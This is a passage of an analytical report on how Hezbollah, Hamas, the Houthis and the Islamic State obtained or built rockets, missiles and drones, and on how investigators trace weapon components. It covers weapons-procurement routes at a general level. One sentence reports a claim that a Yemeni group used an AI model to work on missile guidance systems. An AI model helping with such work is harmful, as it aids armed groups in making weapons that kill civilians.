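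Hezbollah joined Iran's war with Israel on 2 March 2026 and fired thousands of rockets. A ceasefire is in force again, but Israel is still bombing. In late November its air force hit dozens of rockets and launchers at a training camp, according to JNS's *IDF strikes Hezbollah rockets and launchers in Southern Lebanon* (2026). Israeli troops hold a strip of southern Lebanon five to ten kilometres deep.

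Naharnet's *Israel believes Hezbollah highly likely to intervene if Iran war renews* (2026) reports the Israeli military's latest figures, from army radio, which put Hezbollah's arsenal at about 10,000 rockets and missiles and thousands of explosive drones. Operators steer some of the drones through a trailing optical fibre. These drones fly only 10 to 15 km, and Hezbollah has trained dozens of operators.

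| When | Rockets and missiles | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Eve of the 2006 war | about 15,000 | Israeli sources, in CSIS |
| About 2018 | 130,000 | CSIS |
| 2024, low estimate | 75,000 | Alma, in USIP |
| 2024, high estimate | up to 200,000 | Unnamed experts, in USIP |
| Eve of the March 2026 war | up to 25,000 | Beeri, for Alma |
| November 2026 | about 10,000 | Israeli military, in Naharnet |

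The gap between the two estimates for 2024 is more than eight times the stock of 2006. Almost all the figures also come from one side. Libnanews' *Hezbollah e Iran* (2026) warns that the November numbers are not a verified inventory, and that stockpiled weapons are not necessarily ready to fire. Some of the people who publish such assessments also campaign on them. Sarit Zehavi, who founded Alma, argues in *The illusion of deterrence* (2026) for clear red lines against rearmament and overwhelming responses to attacks.

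Hezbollah appears to be rebuilding, but the extent is less clear. Beeri (2026), in *From a large terror army to a decentralized guerilla threat*, thinks the group has suffered unprecedented damage but is investing in recovery and adapting its forces. Some supplies probably still get in. Ya Libnan's *Dozens of Hezbollah rockets and launchers struck in southern Lebanon* (2026) quotes unnamed sources on smuggling networks through Iraq, Syria and Turkey. It also reports that Hezbollah has restored half its capabilities, but does not explain what that half refers to. Israel also accuses parts of the Lebanese Army of helping Hezbollah hide weapons. In JNS's *IDF: Lebanese Army failed to dismantle Hezbollah weapons site* (2026), the Israeli military says Hezbollah was still using a weapons store months after the Lebanese Army had reported dealing with it.

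Hezbollah may have turned to short-range drones because it lost its supply of large missiles and can build such drones largely from commercial parts. But a drone with a 15 km range is also a sensible weapon against soldiers already inside Lebanon, so Hezbollah might have wanted thousands of them even if the supply road had stayed open.

### Was it the weapons or the organisation?

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, doubts that weapons explain much about how well an armed group fights. For *The 2006 Lebanon Campaign and the Future of Warfare*, Biddle and Friedman (2008) interviewed 36 Israeli officers who had taken part in the fighting. They found that Hezbollah had tried to hold ground, as a regular army would, to protect the areas from which it launched rockets. Its fighters were good at concealment, preparing positions and holding their fire, but poor at large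 manoeuvres and rifle marksmanship.

Hezbollah had no tanks or combat aircraft in 2006, but it inflicted more Israeli casualties per fighter than any of the Arab armies that fought with both in 1956, 1967, 1973 and 1982. Biddle and Friedman also rate Iraq's much more heavily armed Republican Guard well below Hezbollah at concealment and preparing positions. The casualty ratio is a rough measure, since it favours a small force that defends prepared ground in a short war, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that better equipment alone produces better fighters.

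Biddle and Friedman left open why some groups fight this way. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' summary of a later book by Biddle, he argues that a group's equipment matters less than what it thinks is at stake and, increasingly, its political institutions. Hezbollah had an elected council that appointed the secretary-general and oversaw military operations, and people obeyed the secretary-general more because of his office than because of who he was.

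The events of 2024 support him. Hezbollah did worse than in 2006, even though it had at least five times as many rockets and missiles and many of them were better. Israel had penetrated its communications and killed much of its leadership before the group could use most of its stock.

But Biddle writes about how well a group fights, while this report is about where it gets the means to hit new targets. However disciplined its fighters were, Hezbollah could not have hit the Hanit without an anti-ship missile. His argument still matters here because a weapon may do little for a group that cannot use it well, as the IRA found with its SAM-7s. The Revolutionary Guards also spent years training Hezbollah's fighters and commanders, so part of the skill that Biddle and Friedman observed may have come from Iran along with the missiles.

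### How Hamas's rockets got to Tel Aviv

*Another Nakba*, a study of how Palestinian groups acquired weapons between 1987 and 2007, treats the supply of small arms as one of several causes of change in the Palestinian struggle. Hamas began making rockets in its own workshops during that period. In October 2001 it fired the first Qassam, a steel pipe with fins, home-mixed fuel and a small warhead. The rocket flew only three or four kilometres, but it could cross the fence that kept attackers inside Gaza. This was a small leap in capability, and there is no good evidence that it depended on a state. By about 2005, newer versions could fly about 10 kilometres.

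The next gains came through smuggling. In 2006 Islamic Jihad, a smaller Palestinian group with closer ties to Iran, fired the first Grad from Gaza. The Grad is a factory-made artillery rocket with a range of about 20 km. In the war of 2008–09 Hamas hit Beersheba and Ashdod with versions that reached about 40 km. Many such weapons came by sea to Sudan, then overland through Egypt and into Gaza through tunnels under the border. Hezbollah helped, and in 2009 Nasrallah admitted that a man Egypt had arrested was a Hezbollah member who had been moving arms to Gaza.

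| Rocket | First fired from Gaza | Range | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qassam | 2001 | 3–4 km, later about 10 km | Gaza workshops |
| Grad | 2006 | 20 km, later about 40 km | Smuggled |
| Fajr-5 | 2012 | 75 km | Iranian design, probably smuggled |
| M-75 | 2012 | about 75 km | Gaza workshops |
| R-160 or M-302 | 2014 | about 160 km or more | Disputed |
| Ayyash-250 | 2021 | 250 km, by Hamas's claim | Gaza workshops, by Hamas's claim |

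In November 2012 Palestinian groups fired Fajr-5 rockets at Tel Aviv. Mohammad Ali Jafari, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards, said that Iran had not shipped the rockets but had given Gaza the technology to make them quickly. He had a motive to deny shipping them, because that would have broken a United Nations ban on Iranian weapons exports. The Fajr-5s were probably imported, but Hamas did produce its own rocket with a similar range, the M-75.

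Smuggling became much harder after July 2013, when Egypt's army overthrew a president friendly to Hamas and then destroyed most of the tunnels. In March 2014 the Israeli navy stopped a ship in the Red Sea, the Klos C, with 40 Syrian-made M-302 rockets aboard. Four months later a rocket from Gaza landed near Hadera, about 100 km away. Israel identified it as an M-302, but Hamas called it an R-160 and said its own engineers had made it.

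Local production grew after that. Hamas's engineers made rockets from water pipes and explosive taken from unexploded Israeli shells. In May 2021, groups in Gaza fired more than 4,000 rockets in 11 days. On the morning of 7 October 2023, Hamas fired thousands within hours, most of them short-range.

Ismail Haniyeh, who then led Hamas's political wing, told Al Jazeera in 2022 that Iran had given 70 million dollars in military help, that Hamas made some rockets locally, and that the long-range ones had come from Iran, Syria and others. His admission deserves some weight because Hamas usually advertised its own workshops. It suggests that foreign supply accounted for the increases in range to Tel Aviv and beyond, while most of the rockets were made locally.

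### Why drawings are not enough

A drawing gives the size of a rocket and a list of materials. It helps much less with the fuel, which has to set without cracks or bubbles because a flaw can make it burn too fast and burst the casing. People learn to recognise a bad batch through their own failures or from someone who has already had them. Skill that people cannot fully write down is called tacit knowledge. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone, even though they had professional physicists and good equipment and worked in the open. The laboratories that succeeded had contact with people who had already built one.

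Teaching therefore usually means that trainers or trainees have to travel. In *Sharing the Dragon's Teeth*, Cragin and colleagues studied how 11 terrorist groups exchanged technology (RAND 2007). In one case, the Indonesian group Jemaah Islamiyah trained Filipino militants on the island of Mindanao to use remote detonation and switches that set off a bomb when someone tries to disarm it. Jemaah Islamiyah got safe havens in return. The researchers think the training helped raise the number of attacks in the Philippines between 2003 and 2005. In most of the cases both sides gained something practical, and the researchers think this drove the exchanges more than shared beliefs did.

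Their other main example involves the IRA and FARC, Colombia's largest rebel group. In 1998 the Colombian government withdrew its troops from a zone the size of Switzerland for peace talks with FARC. According to RAND, IRA members taught FARC there to use remote detonation and the "Barrack Buster" mortar, and this improved FARC's urban warfare in 2001. The IRA received cash and somewhere to test its own weapons.

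The evidence for this is weaker than that summary suggests. Colombian troops arrested three Irishmen at Bogotá airport in August 2001 on their way back from the zone. The Irish Times' *Claims of flawed evidence dogged Colombian trial* reports that a first test found traces of explosives and cocaine on their belongings, but the test was ruled illegal. The trial judge acquitted them of training FARC. Los Angeles Times' *Colombia Convicts Irishmen* reports that an appeal court reversed the verdict after they had left prison and fled. The men admitted meeting FARC but denied being in the IRA. DW's *Alleged IRA bombmakers granted amnesty* (2020) reports that a special tribunal granted them an amnesty in 2020, but the amnesty does not settle whether any training took place.

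The effect on FARC is also unclear. The journalist Jack Holland quoted sources close to the Colombian security forces who had noticed mortar attacks becoming more accurate over two years. But in May 2002 a FARC gas-cylinder bomb, fired from a home-made launcher, hit a church in the town of Bojayá and killed at least 79 people sheltering there. Vietnam had also trained some FARC members in 1990, and other Colombian rebels had passed on methods they had learned in Cuba and El Salvador. The IRA probably taught FARC something, but these sources don't establish how much of the improvement was due to the IRA.

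### What a pupil needs, and whether it can do without the teacher

FARC was well placed to learn because it already had explosives experts and a large area where it could practise undisturbed. Researchers who study organisations call the ability to use outside knowledge "absorptive capacity". For a rocket programme, it depends on people with some engineering skill, a supply of materials, and a place to test and fail. Hamas had much more of this capacity after it took over Gaza in 2007, and it could fire test rockets out to sea. The IRA had good engineers but could not practise with its Libyan missiles. In a later report on how violent groups adapt, RAND advised governments to limit these groups' access to military materials and technology and their ability to hold territory, which would deprive them of much of this capacity.

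A group that has been trained can go on to train others. Saudi and Emirati officials have said, publicly if not directly to CSIS's researchers, that Hezbollah members worked with the Houthis on rockets. A sponsor that trains one group may therefore help arm others it has never met, or may use the first group as a go-between, as Iran often has.

How much Hamas still needed Iran depended on the weapon. The two fell out in 2012, when Hamas refused to back Assad in Syria's civil war, and relations recovered only around 2017. Hamas lost much of its Iranian funding in between, yet groups in Gaza fired about 4,500 rockets and mortar rounds in the 2014 war. Hamas had clearly learned to make simple rockets without regular help. But its rockets remained unguided, while Hezbollah, which could bring in weapons by road from Damascus, acquired missiles that could hit a particular building. Iran could teach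 Hamas to build a longer rocket, but someone still had to supply guidance units and good test equipment.

Hamas needed workshops to make even simple rockets. Israel's invasion of Gaza after Hamas's October 2023 attack destroyed most of the workshops, and on the first anniversary of the attack Hamas fired just five rockets at central Israel. Its surviving engineers presumably still knew how to build more, but they had lost most of the machines, materials and safe places they needed.

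## How did the Houthis get ballistic missiles and long-range drones?

The Houthis have received some finished weapons, as Hezbollah did by road, and learned to build others, as Hamas did with crude rockets behind a blockade. They are a Shia religious and military movement from the mountains of northern Yemen. They took the capital, Sanaa, in September 2014, and the next year a coalition led by Saudi Arabia intervened on the side of the recognised government. According to The Century Foundation, an American research institute, the Houthis' most advanced weapons in 2014 were rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles. A decade later they were hitting Israel with ballistic missiles and had frightened most ships away from the Suez Canal.

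### The first ballistic missiles came from the Yemeni army

Advisers from Hezbollah, an ally of Iran, began working with the Houthis around 2006. In January 2013 American and Yemeni naval forces stopped the Jihan 1, a boat carrying Katyusha rockets, explosives and portable Iranian air-defence missiles. The crew told UN investigators they had sailed from Iran. A former Houthi smuggling coordinator claims this cargo was a fraction of what Iran's network was sending, but none of the known shipments before 2014 included a ballistic missile.

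The Houthis got their first ballistic missiles by taking over the army's stocks along with the capital. These were mainly Soviet-era and North Korean Scuds, and army units that had sided with the Houthis knew how to fire them. By this report's definitions, the first ballistic missile attacks were a capability leap that came from leakage, not from a sponsor. But nobody was replacing the missiles, and the Century Foundation's researchers think the Houthis had probably used up the longer-range ones by mid-2017. They think that from about 2018 the Houthis relied on weapons that Iran had supplied or designed. Without Iran, the Houthis would probably still have fired ballistic missiles at Saudi Arabia, but only for about two years.

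Their air defences developed in a similar way. The War Zone's *Yemen-Bound Missile Parts, Sensor Systems Seized In SEAL Raid* describes how they adapted Soviet-designed air-to-air missiles and used infrared cameras on the ground to find targets for them. Later they acquired an Iranian missile, the 358, which can loiter while it looks for a target. The Houthis have used it to shoot down as many as 25 American Reaper drones, together worth more than $750 million.

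### Longer range, with mixed results

The Qasef-1, an early Houthi drone, could fly an estimated 200 km, according to *Evolution of UAVs employed by Houthi forces in Yemen*, a study by Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones. By 2025 the Houthis had hit targets 2,000 km away with missiles and 2,600 km away with drones, according to the Century Foundation. No part of Israel is that far from Yemen in a straight line, so the drone figure probably measures a roundabout route.

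Before October 2023, the Houthis fired at least 1,000 rockets and missiles and launched more than 350 drone attacks against Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and rivals inside Yemen. The cross-border attacks helped push both Gulf states to look for a way out of the war. After Hamas attacked Israel that month, the Houthis began attacking Israel and ships in the Red Sea, saying they were acting to support Gaza. Over the next two years, they carried out more than 115 complex attacks on merchant ships and warships.

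The Houthis combined advanced weapons with small boats and simpler arms in these attacks. The *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025), from the UN Security Council's sanctions monitors, describes the usual pattern. Men in small boats surrounded a ship and fired rockets, grenades and small arms, drones joined in, and missiles followed. The Maritime Executive's *UN Report Details Houthis' Attack Capabilities* explains that the ballistic missiles could not hit a moving ship, so the boats and drones had to stop it first. An attack on the cargo ship Minervagracht in September 2025 suggests that the Houthis may have solved this problem. By then they had sunk four ships, and traffic through the Suez Canal had fallen by 70 per cent.

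Their record against Israel was poorer. The Israeli government told the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen that the Houthis fired 101 ballistic missiles at Israel between September 2024 and 7 July 2025. Israel intercepted 57, 38 failed, and four hit the country. The failure rate of more than a third could be due to bad assembly in Yemen, bad parts, or damage on the journey there.

### How investigators trace a weapon

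Investigators start with either debris from an attack or cargo from a captured boat. Debris proves that the Houthis used a weapon, but it is often burnt or in pieces. Seized parts are intact, and the boat's crew may reveal where they loaded them. UN investigators depend heavily on both because the Houthis do not let them into Houthi-controlled areas.

The investigators photograph and measure each part and copy its markings. With a serial or batch number, they can ask the manufacturer who bought the part, then ask each buyer in turn who bought it next. They often cannot finish the trace because someone does not answer. The Panel sent 87 letters to governments, companies and other organisations for its 2025 report, and 55 were still unanswered in mid-August.

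Investigators also compare the whole weapon with known ones. Conflict Armament Research found that the Qasef-1 drone is virtually identical to Iran's Ababil-T in design, size and capability. An arms expert hired by the Century Foundation found an Iranian counterpart for every major Houthi missile and aerial drone. Such matches show who designed a weapon but not who built it, which workmanship can help establish. Around 2020, investigators noticed that some Houthi missiles, drones and landmines were more crudely built than earlier Iranian-made ones, and concluded that people were assembling them in Yemen.

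Small electronic parts can be the best evidence of where a drone came from, because it is much harder to explain why an independent workshop would use the same unusual part than why it would copy a drone's shape. Popular Science's *Iran built a guided missile in a drone’s body for rebels* describes how Conflict Armament Research linked a drone captured in northern Iraq, another that had crashed near Aden airport, and an intercepted shipment of drone parts through a single production batch of gyroscopes, the devices that keep a drone steady. Gyroscopes in the drones that attacked Saudi Arabia's oil industry also matched ones from Iranian drones that had come down in Afghanistan and Iraq, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Devices Found in Houthi Missiles, Drones Link Iran to Attacks*. Conflict Armament Research had found these gyroscopes only in drones that Iran made.

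Production dates help too, since a missile with a chip made in 2024 did not come from the army's old depots.

The method works on states as well as rebels. IISS's *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (2025) used it on Russian, Iranian and North Korean debris to see how well export controls were working. But the name on a chip doesn't reliably show who made it or where, because companies may manufacture in other countries and some chips are counterfeit. Investigators can also examine only what someone has recovered. The Houthis have fired hundreds of ballistic missiles, yet navies and police have captured only five motors for them, all in one shipment in January 2024. *Seized at Sea* (2024), a timeline of missile-related seizures by Western and Saudi navies, has 13 entries from September 2015 to January 2024 but none between March 2016 and November 2019,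 when the Houthis switched to Iranian designs.

### The dhow of June 2025

In June 2025 the National Resistance Forces, a Yemeni faction loyal to the government, stopped a dhow (a traditional cargo boat) sailing from Djibouti to the Houthi-held port of Salif. It was carrying an estimated 750 tons of weapons, components and chemicals, the largest documented Iranian arms shipment to the Houthis.

The cargo included at least six Ghadir anti-ship cruise missiles, more than fifty seeker heads for guiding missiles to their targets, more than a hundred drone engines and dozens of parts for the 358. It also included a Ghaem-118, an anti-drone missile that Iran had unveiled only months earlier, and parts for a rifle that the Houthis say they make themselves. Government forces found manuals in Farsi and DNA kits belonging to the Iranian police. According to FDD's Long War Journal (2025), the National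 Resistance Forces said a company tied to Iran's defence ministry had made many of the systems.

The captured crew reportedly said the dhow had made the same trip twelve times in 18 months. If that is true and the loads were similar, about 9,000 tons got through before this shipment. But the claim comes from the Houthis' enemies, who were holding the crew prisoner.

Conflict Armament Research's *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* is the most detailed public study of such cargoes. Its investigators examined more than 800 missile and drone components from boats stopped in the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025, mainly from this dhow. They linked the parts to at least a dozen weapon systems, including ten types of missile. Some of the electronics were less than two years old, so whoever bought parts for the Houthis could still get new ones.

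Many of the parts had coded labels with the Iranian name of the missile they belonged to. Parts for the air-defence missile that the Houthis call the Saqr, for example, were labelled "358". The investigators, quoted in the Jerusalem Post, concluded that the labels were probably assembly instructions. They also concluded that the Houthis still depended on outside supply and had limited industrial capacity for advanced missiles and drones. Rob Hunter-Perkins, who co-wrote the study, called the shipments "DIY kits" in an interview for *Houthis expand arsenal with drones and missiles from Iran* (AlTaher, 2026). He thinks that sending missiles in pieces makes them harder to detect.

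The investigators could link only 5 per cent of the parts to Iranian production. The rest had the marks of companies in countries such as China, Germany, Japan, Switzerland and the United States. The 5 per cent figure doesn't measure Iran's contribution, because Iran builds its own missiles and drones largely from foreign electronics, and in this case somebody on the Iranian side had apparently collected the parts, sorted them by missile and labelled them. A count of parts also gives a cheap connector the same weight as a seeker head. Still, the figure raises the possibility that the Houthis could buy many of these parts without Iran.

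### What the UN's investigators concluded

The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen has become less certain that the Houthis must get finished weapons from outsiders. Its 2024 report documented a large display of missiles and drones at a parade in Sanaa the previous September. It also reported that military experts, Yemeni officials and even people close to the Houthis believed the group could not develop and produce complex weapons without foreign support.

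The 2025 report is weaker on arms because the UN had not appointed the Panel's arms expert in time. The Panel had not yet inspected the dhow's cargo and said only that the missiles had characteristics similar to those of Iranian weapons. Its evidence on smuggling was stronger. At Aden, a government-controlled port, customs officers had found drone engines and flight controllers in a consignment of "fabrics" from China. In July 2025 they opened containers that supposedly held aluminium and steel for construction, and found carbon fibre for drone wings. Little effort had been made to hide it, since the ship had been heading for Hodeidah, the Houthis' main port.

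The Panel also found that American and Israeli bombing in 2024 and 2025 did the most harm by destroying stored weapons, and that it killed technicians and drone operators. But the Houthis still knew how to make weapons, and Hezbollah advisers were still helping them with missiles and drones.

*UN Panel of Experts Report* (2026), an Arabic article by Khabar News Agency, summarises the Panel's latest findings. Since 2018 and 2019 the Houthis have increasingly combined imported parts with local manufacture to produce drones, ballistic missiles and cruise missiles. They use ordinary batteries, electric motors, satellite navigation units and flight controllers based on Pixhawk, a design that civilian drones also use. Khabar is hostile to the Houthis and calls them terrorists, but this part of its account fits what customs officers have found at Aden.

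The Panel also compared Yemen's imports of certain chemicals and electronics in 2014 and 2024. It thought changes in these figures could point to risks but not prove military use. Part of the problem is that customs categories often group parts suitable for missiles with parts for washing machines.

### Do the Houthis assemble kits or make weapons?

The dhow's cargo supports the view that the Houthis assemble Iranian kits and could not continue without Iranian supplies. The labels had Iranian names, and one of the missiles was new even in Iran. The boat was also bringing the Houthis Iranian air-defence missiles, which undermines their claim to have been shooting down American drones with missiles they had made themselves.

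A Century Foundation report, also published by the conflict research programme XCEPT, takes a different view. XCEPT summarises it as showing that the Houthis now make many of their systems inside Yemen. The researchers interviewed about 150 people and compiled a database of almost 140 seizures. In 2020, components and raw materials, mainly for landmines, made up some 35 per cent of the seizures. In 2024 and 2025, materials for making arms made up more than 80 per cent of the items. From 2021 to 2025, 35 per cent of the items originated in China and 21 per cent in Iran. In 2025, officials at Aden also stopped computer-controlled lathes, robotic welders and equipment for making circuit boards, which a group that only assembled kits would probably not need.

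These percentages are weaker evidence of Houthi manufacturing than they look. An Iranian missile sent in pieces presumably counts as components, so the share of components could rise even if the Houthis manufactured nothing. The figures also depend on where officials search. Israeli strikes on Hodeidah led ships to unload at Aden, where cargo rose from 920,000 tons in the first half of 2024 to 1.27 million in the first half of 2025. Some of the increase in seizures of Chinese goods must therefore be trade that used to reach the Houthis undetected. That suggests their commercial supply was already large before 2025, but it doesn't show how much they were manufacturing from it.

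The researchers also used satellite images to measure light at night around six sites where they suspected the Houthis of making or storing weapons. The lights grew brighter from 2020, most quickly between 2023 and 2025, as component seizures and attacks on ships increased. Brighter lights indicate more activity at the sites, but not whether people were building missiles or unpacking them.

The Century Foundation and Conflict Armament Research disagree less than their headlines suggest. The Century Foundation accepts that all advanced Houthi weapons are of Iranian design. It thinks the Houthis make the missiles' bodies, fuel and explosives but depend on Iran for the designs, the guidance systems and parts that are hard to make, such as fins and motors. Conflict Armament Research accepts that assembling a missile takes some technical skill. As early as 2020, it had found that the Houthis made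 some drone parts and bought the more sophisticated electronics abroad.

In October 2026 the organisation published evidence that brought it closer to the opposing view. The National's *Houthis make ‘major leap’ building advanced missiles with greater Middle East range* (2026) describes the organisation's study of four containers shipped from China to Aden in 2025 on their way to Hodeidah. They held custom-made metal parts for the Kheibar Shekan, an Iranian ballistic missile, including stabilising fins and pieces of the airframe and of a solid-fuel motor. A Chinese company that advertises custom aerospace parts had made them. The investigators thought the Houthis had ordered the parts without going through Iran's supply network, and that for longer-range missiles they had "moved beyond simply reassembling Iranian systems".

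The Houthis had supposedly depended on Iran for fins and motors, among other things. But someone had to give the Chinese company exact dimensions, and these almost certainly came from Iran. The government also caught this shipment, so it doesn't show that the Houthis can do what they were attempting. Nawaf Obaid of King's College London told The National that the Houthis had not yet mastered the Kheibar Shekan missile and could not build it in large numbers, but that Iranian experts in Yemen were speeding up their progress.

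Guidance seems to be the part the Houthis find hardest to replace. Lebanon24's *Iran Is No Longer the Only Source*, an Arabic article based on a Radio France Internationale report, quotes the defence researcher Akram Kharief's estimate that the Houthis make about 90 per cent of their "Palestine" missile. It isn't clear what the 90 per cent is a percentage of. They still need Iran for the missile's guidance system, some other sensitive parts and the technical plans. Kharief also mentions a September report by the AI company Anthropic that a group in northern Yemen had used its Claude model to work on guidance systems. He does not establish whether the group was the Houthis or whether the work produced anything usable.

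| Weapon | Evidence | Better reading |
|---|---|---|
| Landmines | 1.5 million simple detonators in one seizure in 2021, and thousands of tons of imported chemicals | Local production |
| Qasef and Sammad attack drones | Fibreglass moulds filmed in Yemen; engines and flight controllers on open sale | Local production to Iranian designs |
| Medium-range ballistic missiles | Bodies and fuel from Yemen, machined parts from China, guidance from Iran | In between, with Iran's share probably shrinking |
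| Ghadir anti-ship cruise missiles | Missiles and seekers on the dhow | Iranian supply |
| 358 and other air-defence missiles | Parts with Iranian labels | Iranian kits |

If Iran stopped all help, the Houthis could probably keep making attack drones for as long as they could import civilian goods. Business Today's *How Chinese parts are helping Houthis build weapons inside Yemen*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, reports that buyers can find much of what goes into a Qasef-2K drone on Alibaba, the Chinese online marketplace. The Houthis could probably build ballistic missiles until they ran out of guidance systems, and perhaps less accurate ones after that. Their best air defences and anti-ship missiles would last only until existing stocks ran out. Iran also supplied the drone designs and much of the training, so the Houthis' ability to make drones on their own is a result of Iran's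 help and poor evidence that they would have developed it without that help.

### Iran's denials

Iran admits supporting the Houthis politically but denies helping them obtain arms, according to TRENDS MENA. For a time, the UN's findings did not rule out Iran's denial. An earlier Panel report did not confirm American and Saudi claims that Iran was directly involved, and traced components to people and companies in Oman.

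A 750-ton cargo has made Iran's denial that it arms the Houthis much harder to believe. The cargo included a missile that Iran had only just unveiled, Farsi manuals, and parts sorted under Iranian names. Foreign electronics can reach Yemen without Tehran's knowledge, and a middleman might resell a few Iranian missiles, but a middleman is a poor explanation for a shipment like this. Iran has a reason to deny sending it, because the Security Council has banned arms supplies to the Houthis since April 2015.

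No public evidence shows that Beijing knowingly armed the Houthis. At a Security Council meeting in July 2026, the United States linked China to the Houthis' supplies of goods with both civilian and military uses, and China rejected the charge, according to the United Nations' record. American diplomats, citing a UN agency, said that more than 70 per cent of the restricted goods of this kind seized between January 2025 and April 2026 had originated in China. But a Chinese factory that sells an engine to a Yemeni trader is not a state sponsor by this report's definition.

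### Supply at the end of 2026

The Houthis have several supply routes, and when one closes, the smugglers move to another. The Century Foundation considers direct shipments from Iran, usually by dhow, the busiest and most important. Other goods come through Djibouti and Somalia, in commercial containers from China, or overland from Oman and the Emirates. The UN Panel heard in 2025 that the land crossings from Oman had become the main smuggling route, but Oman insists it guards them strictly.

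Iran has had fewer weapons to spare since the United States and Israel went to war with it in February 2026. In April American officials estimated that it still had about 40 per cent of its attack drones and more than 60 per cent of its missile launchers, according to a New York Times report that Iran Watch (2026) summarised. Iran may still have sent some help by air. In July Yemen's government complained to the Security Council about unauthorised flights by Iran and the Houthis, though it is not clear what was on board.

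The Houthis have used many weapons since then. Arab News' *UN Security Council unanimously agrees moves to halt Houthi drone and missile* reports that they began an offensive in early September that took the port of Mokha and gave them Yemen's whole Red Sea coast. They also fired missiles and drones at Saudi airports and at oil facilities in Yanbu. An attack on Riyadh's main airport in October killed 13 people and may have involved the Palestine-2, their version of the Kheibar Shekan. Researchers at King's College London estimate that Saudi defences stopped 85 to 90 per cent of the missiles.

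An analysis from the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, argued in 2026 that seizures had left the Houthis unable to sustain a missile campaign. The Houthis were still firing at Riyadh in November, which counts against that claim but doesn't settle the dispute over production. The missiles could have come from new workshops or from stocks built up over years, and outside observers can't tell which until the stocks run out.

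Intercepting supplies will probably become harder. The National Resistance Forces, who caught the dhow, were based at Mokha. UN inspectors in Djibouti can examine cargo bound for Houthi ports but cannot seize it. Bloomberg also found 25 shipments this year in which someone changed the name of the Yemeni importer while the goods were at sea.

On 12 November 2026 the Security Council agreed to draw up a list of civilian components and chemicals that states should keep from the Houthis. China, with Russia's support, had resisted the list during negotiations. The Council intends to decide by 11 January what states must do about the items on it. The list could make it harder to order missile fins from a specialist factory, but it will do less to restrict batteries, small engines and flight controllers, which thousands of shops sell to hobbyists and farmers.

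## What have groups built, captured or bought without a sponsor?

Iran taught the Houthis how to use engines and flight controllers that any hobbyist can order, but no state gave such training to the Islamic State, the jihadist group that ruled large parts of Iraq and Syria from 2014. The group was at war with most of the governments around it, yet Conflict Armament Research's *Procurement Networks Behind Islamic State Improvised Weapon Programmes* (2020) describes its production of improvised weapons as among the most sophisticated that any non-state group had achieved. If armed groups can make large gains without a state, the Islamic State should be one of the clearest examples.

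### The Islamic State's factories

In November 2016, investigators followed Iraqi troops into eastern Mosul and examined six weapons plants that the Islamic State had recently lost. Conflict Armament Research's *Standardisation and quality control in Islamic State's military production* (2016) reports that they saw more than 5,000 rockets and mortar rounds at various stages of manufacture in six days. They also examined over 500 finished mortar rounds, most of them labelled October, when the battle for the city had already begun. The investigators thought that total output in the preceding months must have reached tens of thousands. They were extrapolating from one part of the front, but the estimate is modest given how much they found there.

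The group ran its plants as a single system. Each plant usually did one stage of the work and sent the unfinished weapon on to another, and the plants reported their output to a central authority. A Central Organisation for Standardisation and Quality Control issued the specifications, so a mortar round made in one town would fit a tube made in another, as in a regular army.

The Islamic State's factories gave it many more weapons, but let it hit few targets that insurgents in Iraq could not already hit, as they had been firing mortars and rockets at bases and towns since 2003. The factories are therefore good evidence that a group can supply itself with weapons above the level of small arms, but weaker evidence that it can make a leap in capability that way.

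The factories also needed constant deliveries from abroad. Conflict Armament Research traced their supplies to more than 50 companies in over 20 countries, and thinks Islamic State relied heavily on outside resupply until at least 2016. Most of the chemicals came from shops and distributors in Turkey. A small mobile phone shop bought six tonnes of an industrial chemical. An internal Islamic State report describes smugglers who paid local Turkish officials to let goods through a border gate. Bribes to local officials do not amount to sponsorship by Turkey, and the investigators found no evidence that the traders knew who the final customer was.

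Sympathisers abroad also offered technical help. Haisem Zahab, a self-taught engineer in a small Australian town, sent the Islamic State a 288-page report on a device to warn of missile strikes, and also researched rockets. An Australian court sentenced him to nine years in prison in 2019, but prosecutors could not prove that the group had used his work, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, a research centre at the US Military Academy. Zahab complained that his contacts were bad at measuring, which is odd because the weapons from Mosul usually matched their specifications to a tenth of a millimetre. He may have been dealing with the wrong people, or the group may have improved later. Zahab could only send files, so he could not correct such mistakes on the spot as a trainer in the workshop could have.

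### A leap with shop-bought drones

The Islamic State gained a major new capability with drones. In October 2016, a bomb hidden in one of its drones killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining the aircraft. By the following spring, the group was carrying out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month in Iraq and Syria, according to *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018). Most of the drones were ordinary quadcopters that the group's workshops had adapted to drop small bombs. General Raymond Thomas, who commanded American special operations forces, described a day in early 2017 when 70 drones flew, 12 of them overhead at once. The Iraqi advance nearly stopped, and the troops could shoot back only with small arms.

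The drones let the Islamic State attack individual vehicles and depots behind the front line. A fighter near Raqqa told French journalists in June 2017 that drones struck supply lines and ammunition depots there 15 or 16 times a day. *Killer toys* (Waters, 2018) includes before-and-after images that purport to show the destruction of an ammunition store in a stadium in eastern Syria.

No state supplied these drones. The group bought drones and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Two Bangladeshi brothers handled some of the purchases through companies they had set up in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain. Rassler thinks other networks also bought drones for the group, because the sellers that investigators traced from nine recovered drones did not match the brothers' suppliers.

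The Islamic State's drones were a real but small advance. Rassler judges that they killed few people and that their effect did not last long. Only seven sightings were reported in September 2017. But the group was also losing its cities at the time, so the decline does not show that anyone had found a good defence.

The group also wanted much larger drones. In a workshop in Ramadi, investigators found fuselages, wings and gyroscopes for them, along with dismantled shoulder-fired missiles, The Independent reported. The group's buyers acquired plans for a jet engine for large, fast drones and tried to get an automated anti-aircraft system. There is no good evidence that the group used either the engine or the system in combat. The Islamic State had money, territory, workshops and several years to work in, but on its own it produced nothing comparable to the guided missiles that Iran gave Hezbollah.

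### Who helped Hayat Tahrir al-Sham?

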